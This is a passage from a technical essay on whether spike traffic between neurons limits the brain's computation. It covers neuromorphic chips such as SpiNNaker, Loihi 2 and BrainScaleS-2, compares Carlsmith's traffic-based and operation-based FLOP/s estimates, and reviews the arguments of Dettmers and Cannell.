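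Even so, the mouse simulation's estimated 7.31 petaflops was under 2% of what the same number of Fugaku's nodes can reach when solving dense systems of linear equations. Low arithmetic speed alone therefore doesn't show that traffic between neurons is the bottleneck, because the processor may be waiting for data about the inside of a single neuron. If a faithful simulation needs that level of detail within neurons, the number of spikes will be a poor guide to how large a computer it needs.

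## Brain-inspired chips: hardware built around spike traffic

Supercomputers deliver spikes inefficiently because they work best with large blocks of data. Neuromorphic chips, which are modeled on the nervous system, send each spike as a packet of a few bytes and store synaptic weights close to the circuits that use them. One neuromorphic machine was the first to run a standard model of a small patch of cortex in real time, although its chips were much less advanced than those of the supercomputers and GPUs it beat. Its bottleneck was inside the cores, not in the links between chips. Each core had time to look up the synapses of only about 26 spikes per time step.

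### Sharing a wire among many axons

Every neuron in a brain has its own axon, but a chip has no room for that many wires. In *Point-to-Point Connectivity Between Neuromorphic Chips using Address-Events*, Boahen (1999) puts the usual fan-out of a chip's circuits at about ten, compared with several thousand for a neuron. Chips can compensate by sharing wires, which are much faster than axons. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times per second, while a shared set of wires, called a bus, could at the time carry tens of millions of signals per second. One bus could therefore carry the signals of about 100,000 axons.

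When thousands of neurons share a bus, each message must show which one fired. The usual solution is address-event representation (AER), which Boahen credits to Mahowald and Sivilotti. When a neuron fires, the chip sends that neuron's address, a number that identifies it. The message doesn't include the time, because the receiver treats the moment of arrival as the time of the spike. This works only if messages arrive quickly and few go missing, as *A UDP Packet Format Establishing Adress Event Representation Communication* (2025) points out.

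Identifying one of N neurons takes log2(N) bits, which is 12 bits for 4,096 neurons, 20 for a million and 37 for the brain's 1e11. If the timing of a spike carries about 10 bits, as Christiano assumes, most of the bits on the wires of a brain-sized machine would be addresses, which axons don't need.

*A bi-directional Address-Event transceiver block* (2019) reports measurements of a link between two chips. In the worst case, the link carried 28.6 million events per second, each with 26 bits, and used 11 picojoules per event. If neurons fire once per second, one such link could carry the spikes of 28.6 million neurons. If each of a brain's 1e11 spikes per second crossed just one link, sending them all would take only 1.1 watts. In a large machine, however, most spikes would cross many links.

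Neurons that share a bus sometimes try to use it at the same moment. Boahen compares two ways of dealing with this. The simpler one lets neurons send whenever they like and discards any spikes that collide. Suppose that spikes occur at random and that an average of G spikes occur in the time it takes to send one. A spike gets through only if no other spike starts within one sending time before or after it, so the share of the bus's capacity that carries usable spikes is

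G × e^(−2G)

This is never more than 18%. It reaches that maximum when G is 0.5, and by then nearly two-thirds of spikes are lost.

The alternative is an arbiter, a circuit that makes spikes wait their turn. The average wait, measured in sending times, is

G / (2 × (1 − G))

At 95% of capacity, a spike would wait 9.5 sending times, or about a third of a microsecond on the measured link. That delay hardly matters for neurons that time their spikes to a millisecond. But neurons often fire together, so engineers have to design the bus for bursts rather than average traffic.

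### A spike's route through SpiNNaker

SpiNNaker, which the University of Manchester led, uses ordinary low-power processor cores with an unusual network between them. Furber, Lester and colleagues, in *Overview of the SpiNNaker system architecture*, describe a full machine with about 57,600 chips of 18 cores each. Every chip has links to six neighbours. A spike packet has 40 bits, of which 32 identify the neuron that fired and eight are for control. It contains nothing about the targets, so the network has to know where each neuron's spikes should go:

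1. A core updates a neuron, which fires, and sends a packet to the router on its chip.
2. The router compares the neuron's address with up to 1,024 stored patterns. Patterns can ignore some of the bits, so one pattern can cover a whole group of neurons.
3. The matching entry lists the links and cores that should receive the packet, and the router sends a copy to each.
4. Routers on other chips do the same. If a router has no matching entry, the packet carries on in a straight line, as *SpiNNTools* (2018) explains.
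5. A core that receives the packet uses the address to find the neuron's synapses in the memory attached to the chip. It copies that list into its own memory and adds each weight to the right target's input, in the right time step.

Furber and colleagues give an example in which a neuron on chip 6 excites one neuron on chip 0 and another on chip 5. The packet first goes to chip 3, which sends one copy to chip 0 and another through chip 4 to chip 5. This takes four link crossings, while two separate packets would take five because both would have to travel from chip 6 to chip 3. The saving grows when a neuron has many targets in the same direction. In *Analytical Assessment of the Suitability of Multicast Communications*, Plana, Miguel-Alonso and Furber calculated that this copying, called multicast, suits neural networks better than more powerful routers that send each packet to a single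 destination.

Most of the fan-out happens in the last step, inside the receiving cores. SpiNNaker's designers planned for a billion neurons that fire ten times per second and have 1,000 synapses each. A chip with 16,000 of these neurons sends 160,000 packets, or 0.8 megabytes, per second. Its neurons receive 160 million spikes per second. At four bytes per synapse, the chip must read 640 megabytes per second from memory, 800 times as much as it sends.

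Those reads would use nearly two-thirds of the memory's bandwidth, which is about one gigabyte per second. If every neuron in one half of the machine had a target in the other half, each link between chips across the middle would carry about 5 million packets per second, close to its limit of about 6 million.

### Where other chips put the fan-out

IBM's TrueNorth has 4,096 cores, each with 256 inputs and 256 neurons. A grid of synapses in each core can connect any input to any neuron. According to *FPGA Based Emulation Environment for Neuromorphic Architectures* (2020), a spike packet has 30 bits, which give the number of cores to travel horizontally and vertically, the input to use and the time step for delivery. One packet can therefore affect up to 256 neurons in a single core, but reaching a second core takes another packet.

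Intel's Loihi 2 also stores its weights in memory inside its cores. It can send a spike to another chip once and copy it there. eeNews Europe's *Intel launches second generation neuromorphic chip on 4nm* reports that this cuts traffic between chips by a factor of ten or more in common networks.

BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, is closer to a brain than either. Its neurons and synapses are analog circuits whose voltages and currents imitate those of real cells, so the chip doesn't have to fetch a weight to apply it. Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025), in *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, connected several of these chips through a central hub. When a spike leaves a chip, a lookup table gives it a new label, the hub copies it to its destination chips, and a second table translates the label for each receiving chip. The trip takes 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds.

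BrainScaleS-2 runs about 1,000 times faster than a brain, which uses up much of the speed advantage that wires have over axons. Each link to the hub can accept up to 250 million spikes per second, which would be enough for 250 million neurons firing once per second in real time but is enough for only 250,000 at 1,000 times that speed.

Giving every synapse its own circuit also takes a lot of silicon. A BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses, so matching the brain's 1e14 synapses would take more than 700 million chips. Digital chips can use the same circuit for many neurons in turn, but analog circuits that run continuously can't be shared this way.

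These systems also handle congestion differently. A SpiNNaker core can always send a packet, but if a link is blocked, the router tries another route and eventually drops the packet if it still can't get through. In TrueNorth, full buffers hold back the packets behind them, so spikes may arrive late but aren't lost. A BrainScaleS-2 chip uses very small buffers for its internal communication and loses spikes if congestion continues.

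Losing some spikes may be acceptable, since cortical synapses fail to respond to at least half of the spikes that reach them. But a failure at one synapse affects only one connection. A dropped packet can remove the spike from hundreds of synapses at once, so the same loss rate could do more damage.

### A patch of cortex in real time

The best test of SpiNNaker's approach used a model of about one square millimetre of sensory cortex, with 77,169 neurons and 0.3 billion synapses. In *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019) ran the model in real time, in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. An earlier attempt on SpiNNaker had run 20 times slower than real time. The best published results on other hardware were three times slower than real time on a supercomputer and two times slower on a V100 GPU.

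The earlier program had given each core about 80 neurons and made it process all the spikes they received. Giving a core fewer neurons would hardly have helped, because nearly as many spikes would still have arrived. Rhodes and colleagues divided the work among groups of five cores instead. In each group, one core updated 64 neurons, three processed incoming spikes and one generated background input. The five cores exchanged data through the memory on their chip, which kept many packets off the network.

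The neurons produced about 25 spikes per time step on average, but could produce more than three times as many during bursts. A core that processed spikes could handle about 26 per step and discarded the rest. The simulation lost 0.76% of its synaptic events this way, but its firing patterns still closely matched those from NEST, the supercomputer program.

A core at this limit receives 260,000 packets per second, less than a twentieth of what a single SpiNNaker link can carry. Processing a spike took much longer than transmitting it. Even a spike with only one target took 3.55 microseconds to process, most of it spent finding the spike's synapses in memory and copying them. For some groups of neurons, about half of the packets that reached a core had no targets there, and the core detected this only after it had done most of the lookup.

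Rhodes and colleagues conclude that SpiNNaker has overcome the communication bottleneck that holds back supercomputers and GPUs. That seems right for communication between chips, but delivery within a chip was still the limit. The model used 404 chips with at most 192 neurons each, far fewer than the 16,000 per chip the designers had planned. This is partly because its time steps were ten times shorter than planned and its neurons had several times as many synapses.

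The SpiNNaker simulation used 0.63 microjoules per synaptic event, compared with 5.8 for the supercomputer and an estimated 0.47 for the V100. About 70% of SpiNNaker's energy went to keeping the machine switched on, so it would use less energy per event if more of its capacity were in use. At 0.63 microjoules each, the brain's 1e14 synaptic events per second would take 63 megawatts.

### Larger and newer systems

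Later systems have many more neurons. The table combines measurements with the makers' own ratings, and the speeds are relative to a brain.

| System | Chips | Neurons | Synapses | Power | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, patch of cortex | 404 | 77,169 | 0.3 billion | about 590 W | real time |
| BrainScaleS-2, when fully equipped | 24 | 12,288 | 3.1 million | over 400 W | about 1,000 times |
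| SpiNNaker2, one chip | 1 | 150,000 | – | 0.24 to 2.2 W | real time |
| Hala Point | 1,152 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | up to 2,600 W | 20 times |
| Darwin Monkey | 960 | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 2,000 W | – |

In BrainScaleS-2, most of the power goes to the reprogrammable chips that connect the neuromorphic chips. Ilmberger and Schemmel reused the connecting chips from an older system and did not try to make the new system efficient.

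*The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes SpiNNaker's successor, which has 152 cores per chip instead of 18. One chip can handle more than 1.8 billion synaptic events per second. A core can raise its speed and voltage when many spikes arrive and lower them afterwards. In a hand-gesture recognition test, this used 28% less energy than running at full speed all the time. A machine in Dresden has 35,000 of these chips, or about 5 million cores, but in mid-2026 the software to run large networks on it was still under development.

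Hala Point, Intel's largest neuromorphic system, fits 1,152 Loihi 2 chips into a case the size of a microwave oven. All About Industries quotes Hala Point's designers as saying that it runs 20 times faster than a human brain at full capacity, although they did not build it for neuroscience. In August 2025, Zhejiang University in China announced Darwin Monkey, which has more neurons than Hala Point but probably not many more synapses.

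### Which resource runs out first

Intel's figures for Hala Point are enough to work out how many of these systems a brain-sized network would need. Intel lists 16 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 5 terabytes per second of bandwidth between chips, and over 380 trillion synaptic operations per second. Scholze and colleagues list 31 megabytes of memory for each Loihi 2 chip, or about 36 gigabytes for the whole system. The table is based on 100 billion neurons that fire once per second, 100 trillion synapses, one byte per weight and five bytes per spike packet.

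| Resource | Requirement | Hala Point systems needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1e11 | 87 |
| Synapses, by Intel's rating | 1e14 | 780 |
| Memory for the weights | 1e14 bytes | 2,800 |
| Spike deliveries | 1e14 per second | 0.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1e14 bytes per second | 0.006 |
| Bandwidth between chips, for each link a spike crosses | 5e11 bytes per second | 0.1 |

Memory capacity runs out long before anything else. A single Hala Point could apply weights more than three times as fast as this brain needs, but storing them would take 2,800 systems. Intel's own rating implies fewer systems, but it leaves only about two bits of memory per synapse, so Intel must have assumed very small or shared weights. Together, the 2,800 systems would use up to 7.3 megawatts and contain about 3.2 million chips, nearly 200 times as many as a Loihi 2 network can have.

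Bandwidth between chips would be enough if most connections were local. The 2,800 systems could carry about 28,000 link crossings per spike. Suppose the 3.2 million chips form a cube, 147 chips wide, and each neuron has 1,000 targets on randomly chosen chips. The average message would cross about 147 links, so sending 1,000 separate messages would take 147,000 crossings per spike, about five times what the links could carry. Multicast would reduce this, and so would placing neurons close to their targets, as the brain does.

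Storing weights outside the chip would change the result. A SpiNNaker2 chip can have up to 8 gigabytes of external memory, with a bandwidth of 6.4 gigabytes per second. At four bytes per synapse, storing 1e14 synapses would take 50,000 chips, and reading them fast enough would take about 63,000. The limit would then be the number of neurons each chip can simulate, since 1e11 neurons would take about 670,000 chips, or 19 times as many as the Dresden machine has. This comparison is only theoretical, because SpiNNaker2's software for spiking networks cannot yet use external memory, and reading short lists of synapses from scattered locations would lower the bandwidth.

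### What the designs say about the brain

Several teams building brain-like hardware put much of their effort into delivering spikes. SpiNNaker simulated the patch of cortex faster than machines with much better arithmetic, which suggests that they were right to do so. In simulating networks of simple spiking neurons, the main problem seems to be moving and looking up data.

But Furber and colleagues decided in advance to optimise SpiNNaker for simple neurons without dendrites, and they treated processing as effectively free. They acknowledged that researchers disagree about how much biological detail matters. If dendrites do a lot of the brain's computing, a machine that leaves them out will make communication look more important than it is. The popularity of such designs is therefore weak evidence that communication limits the brain.

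Processing also played a larger role in SpiNNaker's plan than "free" suggests, because the designers sized the machine by the processing it needed rather than by the bandwidth of its links. They allowed 20 instructions for each synaptic event, so handling 1e13 events per second required a million cores, each performing about 200 million instructions per second.

Like most neuromorphic chips, IBM's NorthPole stores weights in memory beside its arithmetic units, but unlike them it runs ordinary neural networks without spikes. Scholze and colleagues list it at 2.70 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, almost the same as the 2.77 trillion they measured for SpiNNaker2 when all the data fitted on the chip. A chip can therefore benefit from local memory without using spikes.

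Neither chip is ahead of mainstream AI hardware on this measure. By NVIDIA's figures, a site full of Rubin GPUs performs about 7 trillion operations per second per watt, including the power for its other equipment, though Rubin benefits from much newer manufacturing technology. Intel claims up to 15 trillion for Hala Point, according to Data Center Dynamics. At 2,600 watts, that would be 39,000 trillion operations per second, about 100 times the synaptic operations Intel lists. The 15 trillion figure probably counts operations that the chips skip because an input is zero, much as Graph500 scores count edges that a search never follows.

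Scholze and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations of neuromorphic hardware still lag behind mainstream AI. They compared SpiNNaker2 with an A100 GPU, which dates from 2020. For one layer of a neural network that used each weight only once, SpiNNaker2 took nine times as long as the GPU but used 21 times less energy. For a large matrix multiplication, which uses each weight many times, it took 720 times as long and used four times as much energy, mainly because of its slow external memory. A small language model that processed one input at a time took eight times as long on SpiNNaker2 but used 18 times less energy.

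The GPU would have used less energy per input with a large batch, but a brain doesn't batch its inputs, so the single-input tests are closer to how it works. They suggest that SpiNNaker2's design suits brain-like work better than its results on mainstream AI indicate. However, all of these tests ran on a single chip, so they provide little evidence about traffic across a large machine.

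## How traffic-based and operation-based estimates compare

Carlsmith's report compares the communication method with three ways of directly estimating the brain's computing power. The ranges overlap, but this is partly because two of the methods start by multiplying the same two numbers.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Spike traffic compared with a V100 | 1e11 neurons, 1 spike per second, 10 bits per spike | 1e14 or less |
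| TEPS converted to FLOP/s | 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses, 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, 530 FLOP/s per TEPS | 1e16 to 3e17 |
| Mechanisms | 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, 1 to 100 operations per spike at each synapse | 1e13 to 1e17 |
| Matched functions | Models of the retina, scaled up by a factor of 1,000 to 1 million | 1e12 to 1e20 |
| Energy limit | 20 watts, at least one bit erased per operation | up to 7e21 |

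The mechanistic method adds up the operations needed to model neurons and synapses. The functional method starts with a program that can already do the job of one part of the brain, and scales up the program's computation to the whole brain. The energy limit is based on Landauer's principle, under which erasing a bit of information releases at least about 3e-21 joules of heat at body temperature. The brain uses about 20 watts, which would allow at most about 7e21 erasures per second.

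Carlsmith trusts the mechanistic method most. He thinks 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 1e21 FLOP/s.

Even the energy limit is not certain, because a computer can in principle do very complex calculations while erasing almost no bits, as Christiano points out in Open Philanthropy's notes. He still finds it extremely unlikely that the brain erases less than one bit per useful operation, because hardware that erases so little is very hard to build. He also doubts that the brain gets more computation out of one ATP molecule than engineers get out of one FLOP. If he is right, the brain's ATP supply would lower the limit to 1e20 FLOP/s.

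### The same product twice

Written out, the mechanistic and TEPS-based estimates look very similar:

mechanistic estimate = synapses × firing rate × operations per spike at each synapse

TEPS-based estimate = synapses × firing rate × FLOP/s per TEPS

If each spike at a synapse counts as one operation, AI Impacts' inputs give a mechanistic estimate of 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 FLOP/s, the same numbers as its TEPS estimate. Both estimates rely on the same guess about firing rates, so they are not separate evidence. If neurons fired a tenth as often as assumed, both estimates would fall tenfold and still agree.

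The two formulas differ only in their last factor. Carlsmith's 1 to 100 operations come from models of synapses and the opinions of neuroscientists, while the 530 FLOP/s per TEPS comes from eight supercomputers. For the same synapse count and firing rate, the TEPS-based estimate is therefore at least five times the highest mechanistic one. The ranges in the table overlap between 1e16 and 1e17 only because the low end of the TEPS-based range assumes a lower firing rate than the high end of the mechanistic range. Fugaku's ratio on sparse problems, 78 FLOP/s per TEPS, would make the two methods agree because it falls within Carlsmith's range, but Frontier's ratio would not.

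Christiano's comparison with a V100 has less in common with the mechanistic method, because it uses the firing rate but not the number of synapses. If anatomists found ten times as many synapses, the mechanistic estimate would rise tenfold, but the number of bits that neurons send would stay the same.

The figure of 1e14 hardly depends on the brain, though, because it is the speed of the chip and applies to any brain with less traffic than the chip can carry. An animal with a thousandth as many neurons would have the same upper limit.

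According to the notes, communication estimates may be more robust than computation estimates. This seems right for the traffic itself, since different reasonable assumptions change the number of bytes sent by a factor of about 100. But the estimates are no longer robust once they are converted to FLOP/s, because the choice of machine and of what to match can change the answer more than a millionfold.

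### Trying both methods on the retina

Researchers have measured the information leaving a retina, and several have estimated the computation inside it. Traffic-based and operation-based estimates can therefore be compared for the retina without relying on synapse counts or average firing rates for the whole brain.

Moravec treats the retina as detecting edges and motion. He assumes 100 calculations per detection, ten detections per second and one million output cells, which gives 1e9 calculations per second. Carlsmith also considers two artificial neural networks that predict the output cells' spikes. One uses about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell and the other about 1e8, which gives totals of about 1e13 and 1e14 FLOP/s for a whole retina.

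For the traffic-based estimate, we can use the V100's ratio of about 100 operations per byte of memory bandwidth. At that ratio, the 8.75 million bits per second often quoted for the human optic nerve correspond to about 1e8 FLOP/s, and the 1.6 billion bits per second that the cones produce correspond to about 2e10 FLOP/s.

| Basis | FLOP/s for one retina |
|---|---|
| Traffic in the optic nerve, V100 ratio | 1e8 |
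| Moravec's edge and motion detection | 1e9 |
| Traffic from the cones, V100 ratio | 2e10 |
| First neural network | 1e13 |
| Second neural network | 1e14 |

The two traffic figures fall on either side of Moravec's, but even the higher one is 500 to 5,000 times lower than the neural network estimates. Moravec's figure is probably too low, since the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. The networks may be much larger than necessary. Carlsmith notes that an image classifier can process larger images, in colour, ten times per second with only about 1e10 FLOP/s.

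The estimates differ partly because they are for different tasks. Moravec estimated the computation needed to do the retina's job, while the networks predict the retina's individual spikes. We can't determine from traffic which of these is the right thing to count.

### What can separate traffic from operations

If dendrites do a lot of computing, the number of operations rises without any increase in the number of spikes. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that updates every synapse once per millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. With 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, that takes 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second, regardless of how active the brain is.

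Learning also adds operations without adding spikes. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning fits within the same 1 to 100 operations per spike at each synapse, partly because Lennie estimates that less than half of the cortex's energy is left for anything besides ordinary signalling. He considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in the mechanistic method.

Redundant spikes, like those in the optic axons of awake mice, have the opposite effect. A mechanistic estimate includes computation for every spike, although a program that needed only the information could ignore the redundant ones. Measuring the useful bits would reveal the redundancy, but comparing the mechanistic estimate with a TEPS estimate would not.

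### Hard problems with short answers

A neuron that sends only a few bits per second may still do a lot of computation. Christiano gives the example of deciding whether a logical formula, made up of variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", can be made true. The answer is a single bit, yes or no, but finding it can take many operations.

A formula with 50 true-or-false variables may take only a few thousand bits to write down, but there are 2^50, or about 1e15, ways to set them. Good programs solve most such formulas without trying every setting. According to the notes, computer scientists broadly agree that no method does much better than trying every setting for the hardest formulas, although nobody has proved it.

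The number of bits a neuron sends does not limit how much computation it may take to produce them. If the neuron's output depended on only a few input bits, a lookup table could replace all its internal computation. For 20 bits, the table would need about a million entries. But a neuron with thousands of synapses can receive far too many different input patterns to list in a table.

Christiano doesn't think neurons actually solve problems of this kind. He is very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could recognise handwritten digits. He also finds it hard to name a task for which the detailed behaviour of a neuron's membrane would be more useful than simpler components. These are judgements about what biology can build and what would be useful, and traffic measurements provide little evidence for or against them.

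### Dettmers: computing inside neurons, bandwidth between machines

The AI researcher Tim Dettmers made one of the highest estimates, about 1e21 FLOP/s, in a 2015 blog post. He argued that counting spikes and synapses misses most of the brain's computing because electrical spikes within dendrites also do a lot of processing. In his model, a single neuron resembles a small convolutional network, a type of artificial neural network that slides a grid of weights across its input.

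Nearly all of the total seems to come from Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that make up about 0.1% of the brain's neurons. Dettmers gives each of them 100,000 synapses, five time steps and a grid of 50,000 weights, or 2.5e10 multiplications per update. With 100 million Purkinje cells, 200 updates per second (his figure for the average firing rate) and one addition for every multiplication, the total is 1e21 operations per second. That is about 500,000 operations for each spike that arrives at a synapse.

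Carlsmith puts the cerebellum's share of the brain's energy below 10%, or at most about 1e19 ATP molecules per second. If the cerebellum performed 1e21 useful operations per second, it would perform about 100 per ATP molecule, and Christiano would be extremely surprised by more than one. The assumed firing rate of 200 updates per second is also doubtful, and at one update per second the total falls to 5e18 operations per second.

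More likely, the figure measures how much work it takes to describe a neuron as a convolutional network. Christiano suggests checking for this kind of overcounting by applying the same counting method to a V100. The method should give 1e14 FLOP/s, but one that modelled every transistor would give far more.

Dettmers treated bandwidth as an important limit on computers. He argued that the standard supercomputer ranking greatly overstates useful speed, and that some ranked machines would run deep learning more slowly than a desktop computer because their processors can't exchange updated weights fast enough. He therefore started his forecast from the fastest machine's score on the sparse benchmark HPCG, 0.58 petaflops. Reaching 1e21 FLOP/s from there would take 21 doublings. He expected this by 2053 if each doubling took 1.8 years, and by 2078 if each took three years, the pace he gave for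 network bandwidth.

The best HPCG score had reached 22 petaflops by June 2026, a doubling about every 2.1 years. At that pace, the 21 doublings would be complete around 2059. Network bandwidth improved faster than he expected, at least in NVIDIA's systems, where it grew eightfold between 2017 and 2022.

The forecast, though, combines Dettmers's figure for the brain, which leaves out learning, with his concern about the exchange of weights, which happens during training. It also assumes that human-like AI needs as many operations as his model of the brain. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has a peak of about 1.3e18 8-bit operations per second, less than 1/800 of his estimate. Language models already do skilled work such as programming on racks of this kind.

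### Cannell: the energy of wires

Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, that brains and chips both consist mostly of wiring, and that moving bits takes most of the energy when components are packed densely.

Cannell's example is a GPU that simulates a neural network the size of a brain, with 1e15 bits of weights in memory about 3 centimetres away. Moving all the weights to the processor once takes about 3 kilojoules, so doing it 100 times per second takes 300 kilowatts. A brain moves only its neurons' signals, which he estimates amount to about 10,000 times fewer bits. By the same arithmetic, moving those signals would take 30 watts.

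The 300-kilowatt figure depends on reading every weight 100 times per second. Cannell estimates elsewhere in the essay that an average synapse is active only once every two seconds. A simulation that read weights only when spikes arrived would need 1/200 of the energy, or about 1.5 kilowatts, if it could read scattered weights as efficiently as long blocks.

Cannell estimates operations from synapse counts and firing rates rather than from traffic. He multiplies 2e14 synapses by 0.5 spikes per second and 1 to 10 operations, which gives 1e14 to 1e15 operations per second. He criticises Carlsmith for including poorly informed estimates that make the range too wide. He concludes that a single 2021 GPU could do roughly enough arithmetic for a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory. His solution is to use 1,000 GPUs to run 1,000 copies at once, and the copies would have to share their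 weights.

The essay's most disputed claim was that ordinary wires, in chips and brains, already operate close to a physical limit on energy per bit. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) offered money for serious examinations of his technical claims, whichever side they favoured. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) argued against his wider claim about the brain's efficiency.

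Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, replied in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that sending a bit has no minimum energy that grows with distance. Chip wires use a lot of energy because they run at the voltage the transistors need, about 500 millivolts, when about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a reliable signal. The energy grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires use roughly a million times more than necessary. Tiny voltage converters or new kinds of switches could in principle avoid this waste, but Byrnes did not expect them in commercial chips soon.

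Cannell answered that he regretted the word "fundamental" and had meant a trade-off between energy, space and speed. By his figures, axons with myelin use about a twentieth as much energy per bit per unit of distance as the thinnest axons. He still thought it significant that evolution and engineering had produced wires with similar energy use from very different materials.

If Cannell is right about that, it supports Christiano's default guess that brains and computers are comparable. But the similarity covers only wires, and Lennie's figures suggest it does not extend to computation. Byrnes's objection weakens even the similarity between wires, since chips may use so much energy for reasons unrelated to axons.

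### Simulating a brain or matching it

A simulation that delivers every spike has separate requirements for traffic and operations. The TEPS figure is a minimum for deliveries, and the mechanistic estimate is an amount of arithmetic that is probably enough. Carlsmith's FLOP/s figures assume the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it can use, so a machine could meet them and still be unable to run the simulation. He mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

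Carlsmith warns that none of his four methods gives a minimum amount of computing for a program that works in some other way. He adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computing is enough than that it is necessary.

Christiano expects little difference between simulating the brain's methods and matching its performance. People can do so many tasks that at least one of them probably uses much of the brain's capacity and relies on a method within a factor of 10 or 100 of the best possible. He compares the brain to a 1960s computer, whose method for sorting a list may already have been close to optimal.

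A commenter on Cannell's essay gave a reason to expect a larger difference. Suppose some way of recognising images needs far fewer operations but 1,000 steps in a row. Neurons are too slow to run it, so evolution could not have found it, but a computer could run it easily. Such a program might need much less traffic than a brain, as well as less arithmetic.

Another commenter compared brains to birds, which fly efficiently. Aeroplanes are much faster and can burn far more fuel because fuel is cheap. Likewise, a computer can draw hundreds of watts while a brain is limited to about 20, so the computer can match the brain even if it moves data much less efficiently.

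Matching the brain's operations per second doesn't guarantee matching its speed. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that the brain performs around 1e15 FLOP/s, about the same as an H100. In its example, however, a language model takes 20 milliseconds to produce each token, so each user gets at most 50 tokens per second, even if the hardware has arithmetic capacity to spare.
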